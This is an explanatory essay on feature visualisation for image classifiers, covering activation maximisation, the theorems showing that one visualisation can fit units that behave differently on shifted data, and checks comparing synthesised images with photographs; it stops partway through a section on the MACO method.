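# Feature visualisations, distribution shift and false confidence in image classifiers

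## What is a feature visualisation, and what do people infer from it?

A feature visualisation is a computer-generated image made to show what some part of a trained neural network responds to. Researchers have made such images since 2009, mostly for image classifiers, which assign photographs labels such as "banana" or "school bus". The usual method starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels until the chosen part of the network responds strongly. Often something recognisable appears, such as fur, a floppy ear or a dog's snout. People treat these images as evidence of what a classifier has learned, and can easily go on to infer how it will perform on new photographs. Even an accurate image may not justify that second inference.

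### Classifiers, units and activations

The input to an image classifier is a grid of numbers giving the red, green and blue values of each pixel. CaffeNet, an older network that appears in much of the visualisation literature, takes an image of 227 by 227 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier computes its output in layers, each of which performs many simple calculations on the results of the layer before. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) reports that networks typically have 10 to 30 layers. It describes the first layer as detecting edges and corners, intermediate layers as detecting components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few as detecting whole buildings and trees. The network learns to detect these features during training, when a program runs millions of labelled images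 through it and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside its calculations, until it produces the right labels.

A unit is any part of the network with a measurable response, and an activation is the number that a unit outputs for a given image. The smallest unit is a single neuron, which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds a constant and, in the most common design, replaces a negative result with zero. In a convolutional network, the same detector runs at every position in the image, and its copies together make up a channel, which is also a unit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. The class outputs at the end of the network are units too, one for each label. They begin as raw scores, which a function called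 softmax turns into probabilities that add up to one.

### Activation maximisation

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that edges at a certain angle made the cell fire. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the computer method back to this search for a cell's "preferred stimuli". In an artificial network, calculus gives the direction in which to change an image to increase a neuron's response, so researchers don't need to try one image after another.

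Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named the method activation maximisation. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x, with the network's parameters frozen. They looked for

x̂ = arg max a(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

which is the image with the highest activation among all images of one fixed overall size ρ (the size being the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). The reason for fixing the size is easiest to see in the first layer, where the activation is just a weighted sum of pixels, w·x, plus a constant. If the size could vary, doubling the contrast would double the weighted sum, and there would be no maximum to find. With the size fixed, the answer is x̂ = ρw/‖w‖: the unit's own weights, drawn as a picture. For a unit this simple, and with the limit in this form, the picture is a nearly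 complete description. Anyone who has it can work out the response to any other image, up to a scale and a constant. Deeper units are not weighted sums, and for those Erhan and colleagues said only that the pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing".

The search itself runs as follows.

1. Fill an image x₀ with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the unit's activation.
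3. Compute the gradient ∂a/∂x. For every colour value of every pixel, this is the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly.
4. Move every value a small step uphill: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ, where ε sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising much, or for a set number of steps.

Training uses the same calculus the other way round: it holds the images fixed and changes the parameters.

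Erhan and colleagues tried the procedure on networks that had learned, without labels, to model handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They ran each search from nine different noise images, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a deep unit's response can have many separate peaks and a hill-climbing search may stop at any of them. The agreement broke down on 20-by-20-pixel patches. They warned that it was "perhaps unrealistic" to expect a simple picture of a high-layer unit as images grew. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, nonetheless visualised convolutional image classifiers, whose inputs are far larger.

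### What the penalty adds

On a classifier of full-sized photographs, the plain recipe produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output and gets that label, though a person sees only fine speckle. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got similar results however carefully they tuned the step size. They attribute the noise partly to layers that skip or pool pixels, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A search that starts from a real photograph instead of noise can produce an adversarial example, such as a barely altered picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich".

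Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x), which is large when the image looks unnatural:

x̂ = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

Each step of the search now pulls two ways, towards a higher activation and towards a lower penalty:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R(xₜ)/∂xₜ

One common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle heavily and smooth areas hardly at all. Some methods get a similar effect without an explicit R by blurring the image slightly at each step, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling it at random so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps for most of their images, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and rescaling of up to 5%. The most elaborate approach uses a second network, a generator, trained on photographs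 to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search then changes the list instead of the pixels, so it can only find images that the generator can produce.

Much of the work between 2013 and 2017 went into better penalties. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced several new ones because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognisable images. Mordvintsev and colleagues could turn noise into an image of a banana only after they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs.

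"Recognisable" is a standard that people bring to the image, and a little probability shows where it enters. Let p(x) be the probability of image x under some model of natural pictures, and p(y|x) the probability that the classifier gives to label y on that image. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the activation is the logarithm of the class probability, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of p(x), the search climbs

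log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term comes from the classifier, and the second, the penalty, expresses the researcher's own assumption about what pictures look like. Leaving out the penalty amounts to assuming that all images are equally likely, including speckle.

An assumption of this kind can add things to the picture. With simple penalties, a visualisation of "bell pepper" tends to show bits of shiny green skin scattered over the frame. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network learned the whole pepper or only these local parts, though the scattering could also come from changing pixels one at a time. A generator draws the pepper whole, but a generator trained on photographs would tend to draw whole objects anyway. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that one often cannot tell which details come from the penalty and which from the network, and Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), who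 propose a more recent method called *VITAL*, repeat the criticism of generators. The penalty can also remove things from the picture. Smoothing suppresses real edges along with the speckled noise, and that noise does excite the unit.

There is some evidence, however, that the generator does not overwrite everything. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels in the wrong order, then visualised its units with a generator. The visualisations came out in the wrong colours, as they should have. The test covered only colour, so the question about the whole pepper remains open.

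### Photographs as the alternative

A researcher can also skip the synthesis, run a whole dataset through the network, sort the images by the unit's activation and look at the top ones, often the top nine. These top-activating examples need no penalty, because they are real photographs, but they are hard to interpret. Erhan and colleagues already noted that it is unclear how many to keep, what they have in common and which part of each is responsible for the activation. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a bird on a branch, where one cannot tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch is the cause.

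Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue for synthesis because photographs contain features that occur together. A search that starts from noise has none of these features, and the gradient adds a branch only if branch-like pixels raise the activation. Synthesis, they write, "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". This seems right for a single unit, although a strong penalty for unnatural images can bring the correlations back. They acknowledge this, arranging the methods along a spectrum from unpenalised search to dataset examples, with the risk of misleading correlations growing as the images become more realistic.

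Photographs still have one large advantage: they show what excites a unit weakly and moderately as well as what excites it most, while synthesis generally shows only a single extreme. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit in GoogLeNet, a classifier from Google, whose visualisation has eyes and downward curves, which might suggest that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they synthesised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, so fur looked like a better guess. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour were similar enough to dog fur to excite the unit. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

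### New data

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also remark in passing that dataset-based methods may be less useful for working out what a model will do with "different data". This implies that synthesised images may be more helpful there, which begins to turn a claim about a unit into a prediction about the model's future behaviour.

Suppose a company wants a classifier to tell woks from frying pans, and collects photographs from a recipe website. It uses most of them to set the model's parameters (the training data) and keeps a few hundred out of training to measure accuracy (the held-out data). A shop then uses the classifier on catalogue pictures in which every pan is empty. This is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or studied on and those it later receives. In the recipe photographs, pans containing noodles were nearly always woks. Noodles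 are therefore a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but need not do so elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* (2019) describes a tool that applies feature visualisation to hundreds of thousands of examples of neurons acting together. The researchers used it to see how a classifier distinguished woks from frying pans. Shape mattered, as expected, but so did noodles, and adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the classifier 45% of the time. Accuracy on held-out data would be a poor guide to such a fault, because held-out woks come with noodles too. This is why people hope that looking inside the network might reveal it.

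### Three claims that are easy to run together

When Mordvintsev and colleagues visualised the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had failed to extract the essence of a dumbbell, and guessed that it had perhaps never seen one without an arm holding it. Someone who looks at that picture may come to believe any of three things:

- The pattern excites the unit: an arm with a dumbbell raises the "dumbbell" output.
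- The classifier decides by the pattern: if one erased the arm from an ordinary photograph, the label would change or become less probable.
- The classifier will, or will not, be accurate on new inputs, such as photographs of dumbbells on a rack.

The visualisation is direct evidence only that the pattern excites the unit. Even for a class output, this is not enough to show how the classifier decides, because the label goes to the highest output and so depends on the rival outputs too. Nguyen and colleagues report that an image synthesised for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly as well. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert get better-looking images by optimising the raw score rather than the probability, and note that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the alternatives. Visualisations of hidden units reveal even less about the decision. Olah, Satyanarayan and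 colleagues write that feature visualisation helps to answer what a network detects, but not how the network assembles the pieces into a decision. A visualisation also shows an extreme, and Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, have proved how little an extreme reveals about the rest of a function.

To learn what a classifier relies on, one has to change its input and see whether its output changes. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images to elicit the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" from a captioning network, and got branches with no birds. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph, and the caption still mentioned one. In another case, synthesised videos for a network that recognises activities looked like unrelated frames, and shuffling the frames of real videos left the network's top labels much the same. The noodles in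 the corner of the image were also a test of this kind. *Inceptionism* reports no such test for the dumbbells, so it gives reason to suspect, but not to conclude, that the classifier relies on the arm.

A classifier's accuracy on new inputs also depends on the inputs themselves. A dumbbell classifier that relies on seeing an arm may do very well on photographs from a gym and badly on photographs from a warehouse. Even one that relies on the dumbbell's shape, as it should, may fail on dim or blurred photographs. False confidence is the belief that a classifier will be accurate on new inputs when the only evidence is that some pattern strongly activates a unit.

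### What people have said visualisations show

Researchers differ considerably in how much they claim for feature visualisation. Erhan and colleagues hoped that their techniques could "help understand the nature of the functions learned by the network". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call synthesis a powerful way to find out "what a model is really looking for", but add that feature visualisation alone will never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Görgün and colleagues present it as a way to understand the reasoning behind networks, in a paper that opens with high-stakes decisions. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues come closest to a claim about new data, listing "building confidence about how they will behave in the real-world" among the reasons for explaining a network's decisions. They mean this as a goal for interpretability in general, and they devote a section of the article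 to whether their own displays deserve trust.

Others propose practical uses. Nguyen and colleagues treat the network with the wrong colour order as a lesson in debugging, because a visualisation exposes a bug that accuracy scores might miss. They also suggest building activation maximisation into "the testbeds for AI applications". According to Geirhos and colleagues, who collect many of these statements, Brundage and colleagues (2020) propose using feature visualisations to audit models. OpenAI makes a similar case for activation atlases, arguing that poor understanding of neural networks makes it harder to audit them and to ensure safety when the stakes are high.

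Nearly all the worked examples behind these proposals are faults that somebody found: the arm, the noodles, the missing bird, the wrong colours. A fault in a visualisation gives a researcher something to check, and if the suspicion is wrong, the researcher loses an afternoon's work. A picture with no visible fault is more dangerous. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that visualising a network's representation of a fork can help to check whether it has learned the right features. If the picture shows a handle and tines, an auditor might well pass the classifier, but one image that strongly excites the fork output cannot rule out that tablecloths excite it too.

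*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes the assumptions such an auditor would be making. It argues that visualisations can encourage people to assume that the image represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that the neuron's behaviour represents the network's. It also argues that relying on this kind of intuition has already led to illusory progress in some cases. Even if all three assumptions held on the data a researcher had studied, predicting behaviour on shifted data would also require assuming that the network works the same way there.

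## Why can one visualisation fit both a classifier that copes with new data and one that fails?

A visualisation shows where a unit's activation peaks, and very different functions can peak in the same place. Here is an invented example, much simpler than any real network. A unit for "cow" receives two features of a photograph, each a number from 0 to 1: x₁ measures how clearly a cow-shaped animal appears, and x₂ measures how much grass there is. Compare two versions of the unit:

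A(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

B(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both units have their maximum activation, 1, at (1, 1), a cow on grass, and their minimum, 0, at (0, 0). Adding shape or grass raises the activation of either unit, so activation maximisation reaches (1, 1) for both and produces identical visualisations.

Each unit classifies a picture as "cow" when its activation exceeds 0.5. Half the pictures contain a cow. The shape feature always matches the label, while the grass feature matches it in 95% of the training pictures. The last three columns show how common each kind of picture is in the training data and in two shifted datasets.

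| Picture | A | B | Training data | Grass independent of label | Grass reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 47.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Cow, no grass (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Grass, no cow (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Neither (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.5% | 25% | 0% |
| **Accuracy of A** | | | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Accuracy of B** | | | 95% | 50% | 0% |

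B's accuracy is the share of pictures in which the grass matches the label. On held-out data the two units' accuracies differ by only five points, and they would not differ at all if grass always matched the label. Top-activating examples don't help much to tell the units apart either. Among 1,000 training pictures, 475 show cows on grass and tie for first place on both units, so the top nine look alike. The rankings differ only from the 476th picture on, where A has cows without grass and B has grass without cows.

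### The theorems

Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. In their set-up an image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function f that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. They are generous to the method. A real search only approximates the maximum, but their imaginary user receives the exact maximum and the exact minimum:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

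The visualisation Φ(f) gives the user the images with the lowest and highest activation, along with those two activations. The user then needs a rule for predicting the activation for every other image from these four items. Geirhos and colleagues call this rule a decoder, D. It can be a formula or a person with good intuition, but it has to make the same predictions whenever Φ(f) is the same. Its error is ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞, the largest gap between predicted and real activation over all possible images.

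Proposition 1 sets the standard to beat. Some decoder always achieves

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

because a user can guess the halfway value for every image. For either cow unit, someone who always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. This takes no understanding of the unit at all.

Theorem 1 concerns a user who also knows that f belongs to some class of functions G, such as all neural networks. For every decoder D and every f in G, there is another function f′ in G with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

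‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

For every unit, there is another unit of the same class with an identical visualisation, and the user's worst error on that second unit is at least as large as the worst error from blind guessing. The theorem covers five classes: all functions, neural networks, trained neural networks, monotonic functions, and piecewise affine functions, whose graphs consist of straight pieces.

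The proof needs only two functions. With a single input, a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, they are

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

The first function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, while the second reaches 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. (Tilting the flat parts very slightly would make each minimum and maximum unique and change almost nothing else.) At x = 0.5, the activations are 0 and 1. The decoder must give the same answer for both functions, so any answer will be wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of them.

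A classifier with a threshold may not need the exact activation, only whether it is high or low. Theorem 2 rules out even this. Let m be the halfway value, (f_min + f_max)/2, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Unless f is constant, it has a twin f′ in the same class, again with the same Φ, such that

‖1[f′ > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′)) > m]‖∞ = 1

so for at least one image the user puts the activation on the wrong side of halfway. The same pair of functions proves it, since at x = 0.5 one is below m and the other above. For the cow units, the image could be a cow on a beach.

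### Which extra knowledge helps

Geirhos and colleagues list ten things a user might know about f. "Yes" in the table means that the user can predict every function in the class on every image. "No" means that, apart from a few special cases, every function in the class shares its visualisation with another that gives different outputs on some images, so the user cannot predict both correctly.

| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x), exactly or within a chosen error? | Can the user tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
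|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a trained neural network | No | No |
| Its Lipschitz constant, L | No | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

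Knowing that f is a neural network excludes neither f₁ nor f₂, because a single standard hidden neuron, which replaces negative values with zero, can compute either one. Knowing that the network is trained doesn't exclude them either, because Geirhos and colleagues define a trained network as one with the lowest possible average error on some distribution of inputs and labels, and the user doesn't know which distribution. To make f₁ the best fit, they choose x uniformly and assign the label 1 with probability f₁(x). The same method works for f₂. A user who knew the training data could rule out many twins, but not all of them. For example, if grass had matched the label in every training picture, A and B would both have classified the data perfectly, and no training picture would have shown a cow on a beach.

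A monotonic function never falls as its inputs rise. Both cow units are monotonic, so a user who knows this can conclude that grass does not lower the activation, but not how much grass raises it. Convexity is a stronger condition, under which the function's graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. This excludes f₂ but leaves f₁ and the straight line f(x) = x. They differ by 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the unavoidable error falls from half of the range to a quarter. At x = 0.6 their activations are 0.2 and 0.6, which are still on opposite sides of the halfway point.

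A constant function has f_min = f_max, so its minimum and maximum give its value everywhere. An affine function of one input, f(x) = ax + b, is a straight line, and the minimum and maximum are two points on it, which determine a and b. With two inputs the graph is a plane, and two points don't determine a plane. The planes for the cow units share the points at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but tilt differently around the line through them. (The proof by Geirhos and colleagues makes a small error in treating an affine function as fully recoverable whenever its minimum is at (0, 0). The cow units are a counterexample.) ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 150,528 inputs.

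The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two inputs. The functions f₁ and f₂ have stretches with slope 2, twice the average slope from minimum to maximum. If the user knows that L is 1.5, both functions are impossible, and the activation at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. If L is 1, only the straight line is possible. If L is 2 or more, f₁ and f₂ are both possible, and the user can do no better than guess.

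But with more than one input, even the smallest possible L may not be enough. Geirhos and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any one number. By that measure, any function that rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1) must have an L of at least 1, and both cow units have an L of exactly 1. Yet their activations for a cow on a beach, (1, 0), are 0.9 and 0.1. They can differ this much because (1, 0) is as far from each extreme as the extremes are from each other. A small L therefore narrows the range of possible activations only for images close to the minimum or the maximum.

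It is also hard to prove that L is small. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, their simple lower and upper bounds are about 40 orders of magnitude apart. They argue that the true value is probably near the lower bound. In a toy problem with two inputs, the bounds were about 136 and 389, and a search over a million points gave 144. But a guarantee about unseen images has to use the upper bound.

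Another option is to fix L when designing the network. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022) does this with L = 1, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that following the gradients of such networks can produce convincing feature visualisations. However, convincing visualisations don't guarantee accurate predictions, and with thousands of inputs the problem of the cow on the beach would remain.

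### Worst cases and typical networks

These are worst-case results. They show that for every unit there is another possible unit with the same visualisation but different behaviour, not that training ever produces that other unit. If training always produced units like A, a user who always assumed A would be right.

Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not contrived ones that training would never find, and that each belongs to a large family of similar functions. They also concede that some may be much more likely than others, depending on the training data. Estimating how likely would require knowing which functions training tends to produce on realistic data, which they leave as an open problem. Another objection is that they measure error at the single worst image, which might be noise that no camera will ever record. In the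 proof, at least, the failure extends beyond one point, since f₁ and f₂ differ by half of the range on average, and the cow units disagree about ordinary photographs too.

I think the objection is correct as far as the theorems go, but it does less for visualisation than it may seem to.

 Suppose that someone knows how common the two kinds of unit are and then sees a visualisation v. By Bayes' rule,

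P(A | v) / P(B | v) = [P(v | A) / P(v | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

When both units produce the same picture, the first ratio on the right is 1, so seeing the picture does not change the odds. If nine in ten trained units resembled A, a user could be 90% confident in the classifier with or without seeing the picture. The picture is evidence only if units like A and units like B tend to produce different pictures, which only experiments on trained networks can establish.

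*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence about how common units like B are. The researchers trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on drawings in which these cues conflicted. All three types of network relied almost entirely on colour, and two of them identified the shape correctly only one time in three, which is chance. The preference held across ten random starting points. The researchers also found that parameter settings that rely on the preferred cue fill far more of the space of possible settings than those that rely on the other cues.

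Training need not favour the more reliable feature, so a network in the cow example could rely on grass even though grass is slightly less reliable than shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) shows this using artificial datasets with two features. One predicted the label 90% of the time, and the other was less predictive but easier to extract from the input. When the less predictive feature was easy enough to extract, networks with hidden layers could prefer it, while linear models were nearly unbiased. In a test with images, a ResNet-18 favoured the larger of two coloured objects even when its colour was less predictive. Grass often fills more of a photograph than the cow does, so a unit like B is a realistic possibility.

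The order in which a network sees its training pictures may matter too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) hypothesises that a cue's reliability early in training affects how much the network relies on it later. If so, even a complete list of the training pictures might not be enough to tell which unit one has.

None of these experiments compared visualisations. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) provide a closer parallel to the cow units in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. They trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training images, each shape had its own position, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest "square" scores were all large squares,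 with no sign of the position cue. Three of six images with scores near zero showed other shapes on the left, where squares usually appeared. This small demonstration used computer-drawn shapes from a dataset, not feature visualisations, and a cue present in 60% of training images did not harm accuracy on unbiased test images. O'Mahony and colleagues report the same pattern at cue levels that did harm accuracy.

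In larger networks, too, most of a neuron's effect comes from outside its highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 100 images that activated a channel most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for about 1.5% of its effect, and the top 10% accounted for only 31%. One channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) also reports that masking lower activations changes a network's predictions about as much as masking the highest ones.

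The theory also predicts that, in typical networks, units that behave more linearly should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues checked this on 84 units, using existing measurements of how well people could interpret them. They followed the search for a highly activating image and recorded how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps were somewhat easier to interpret (correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight path, showed no relation to interpretability (correlation 0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

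### What would restore the inference

One remedy is to change the limit on the image. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a penalty could make affine units predictable. Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall size of the input. If we fix it at 1 for the cow units, the search ends at about (0.99, 0.11) for A and (0.11, 0.99) for B, so A's picture is nearly all cow and B's is nearly all grass. This works only for weighted sums, and a penalty learned from photographs of cows on grass could pull both pictures back towards a cow on grass.

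A more direct remedy is to measure the activation somewhere other than the peak. If the user knows that the cow unit is a weighted sum with its minimum at (0, 0) and its maximum at (1, 1), one photograph of a cow on a beach is enough to distinguish A from B. An activation of 0.9 means A, and 0.1 means B. On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore and generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. Here the visualisation would suggest that grass might matter, and the beach photograph would test it. A user who didn't know that the unit is a weighted sum could generalise much less from the result and would need to test photographs of many cows in many places.

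Researchers can also describe the whole range of a unit's activations. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) treats activation as the height of a landscape and studies its contours, the sets of images that produce equal activation. The cow units have the same peak, but A's contours run almost parallel to the grass axis and B's almost parallel to the shape axis. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron by a weighted list of concepts, which has the same form as the equations for A and B. One such list begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They check each description by using it to predict activations on images that were not used to make it. Those images come from the same dataset, so a good score does not show that the description will hold on shifted data.

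## Does a network process a visualisation as it processes real images?

A classifier is trained only on photographs. The search for a feature visualisation starts from noise and usually ends with an image that no camera could have taken. Training does not determine how the network should respond to such an image. Using a synthesised image to explain how a network processes photographs therefore involves a distribution shift, even before anyone makes a prediction about new data.

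The shift is large enough for a small network to detect. Geirhos and colleagues trained one to tell ImageNet photographs from visualisations at different stages of the search, and it classified 99.49% of test images correctly. It did nearly as well (99.19%) on visualisations of a ResNet-50 with extra training against adversarial examples, although all the visualisations in its training data came from another network.

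Visualisations can also excite a unit far more than photographs do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied activation maximisation to a model that predicts human brain activity from video. For a brain region that responds to faces, the synthesised image produced a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The comparison used only one photograph, and the model is not a classifier, but activation maximisation works the same way on classifiers.

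The same high activation can arise in different ways. Suppose a "cat" output adds the activations of two earlier units, one that responds to paws and one that responds to a fine texture rarely found in photographs. A search can raise the output through either unit. If it uses the texture, the resulting image does activate the "cat" output, but it is a poor guide to how the network recognises cats in photographs.

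### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for this problem. They ran it on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) and visualised class outputs instead of hidden units, because a class output's label shows what it should respond to. If a visualisation of "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

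1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and synthesise ten visualisations of each.
2. Run these images and ImageNet photographs through the network and record the activations in every layer. Leave out any photograph that the network labels wrongly.
3. Take two images and, for each of them, rank all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest. The Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.
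4. Average this correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class (s_same), pairs of photographs from different classes (s_diff), and pairs made up of a visualisation and a photograph of its class (s_vis).
5. Rescale the result for each layer:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A score of 1 means that, in that layer, visualisations of cats resemble photographs of cats as much as the photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means that the visualisations resemble photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes do. Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest contains 802,816 activations. Comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used ten classes and only a sample of the pairs.

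The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

### What a low score means

The low scores in the earliest layers are weaker evidence than those in the middle layers. Early layers detect edges and colours, which cats and aeroplanes share, so s_same and s_diff may be close together there. If they were 0.32 and 0.30, a change of only 0.01 in s_vis would change the score by 0.5. The researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by dropping the few layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothing the curve across neighbouring layers. The correlation also depends on position, so a visualisation that repeats a cat's face across the frame will differ from a photograph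 of one cat even if the same channels respond to both.

A reviewer asked whether visualisations fail the check because they are unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated s_same and s_diff using two other photograph collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same kind of object from these collections still activated much more similar units than a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph of the same class did. The researchers infer that either unfamiliarity is not the cause, or visualisations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

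One weakness of this control is that both photographs in each pair come from the new collection, so they share whatever makes it unfamiliar. A closer comparison would pair an ImageNet photograph with an ImageNet-V2 photograph of the same class. But both of the researchers' explanations count against using visualisations as evidence about photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation may have different edges and colours from a photograph, but they object that the mismatch continues into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, such as paws. A defender of visualisations could reply that agreement in the layer just below a class output is enough to show what the output responds to, because the output takes its input from that layer. This supports the claim that the pattern excites the output. But the agreement is partly a product of the search, which can raise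 the class output only by raising the late activations that feed it, and similar late activations can arise from different earlier ones.

The earlier layers matter a great deal for predicting how a network will handle new data, because blur, dim light and unusual backgrounds alter the pixels, and the effects pass through the early and middle layers before they reach the class output. If a snout in a visualisation activates the "dog" output through different middle-layer units than a snout in a photograph does, the visualisation gives little indication of whether a blurred snout will still activate it.

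Geirhos and colleagues call passing the check necessary but not sufficient. In their example, which closely resembles the cow units A and B, every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would still pass. Top-activating photographs pass automatically because they are real images, but they did not help to tell A from B.

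The published result covers one ordinary network (Inception-V1), one way of making visualisations and ten classes. Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualisations show something else entirely, with little change in its ImageNet accuracy (from 69.1% to 68.7% in one of their experiments).

### Making visualisations more like photographs

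If visualisations are too far from photographs, an obvious remedy is to bring them closer. An early attempt works on the frequencies in the image. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves, from broad gradients to fine speckle. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests lie. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that visualisations of a modern network contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, sets the magnitudes r to their average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases φ:

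φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ crops the image at random and adds noise, a is the unit's activation, and E is the average over these random changes. The choice is based on experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

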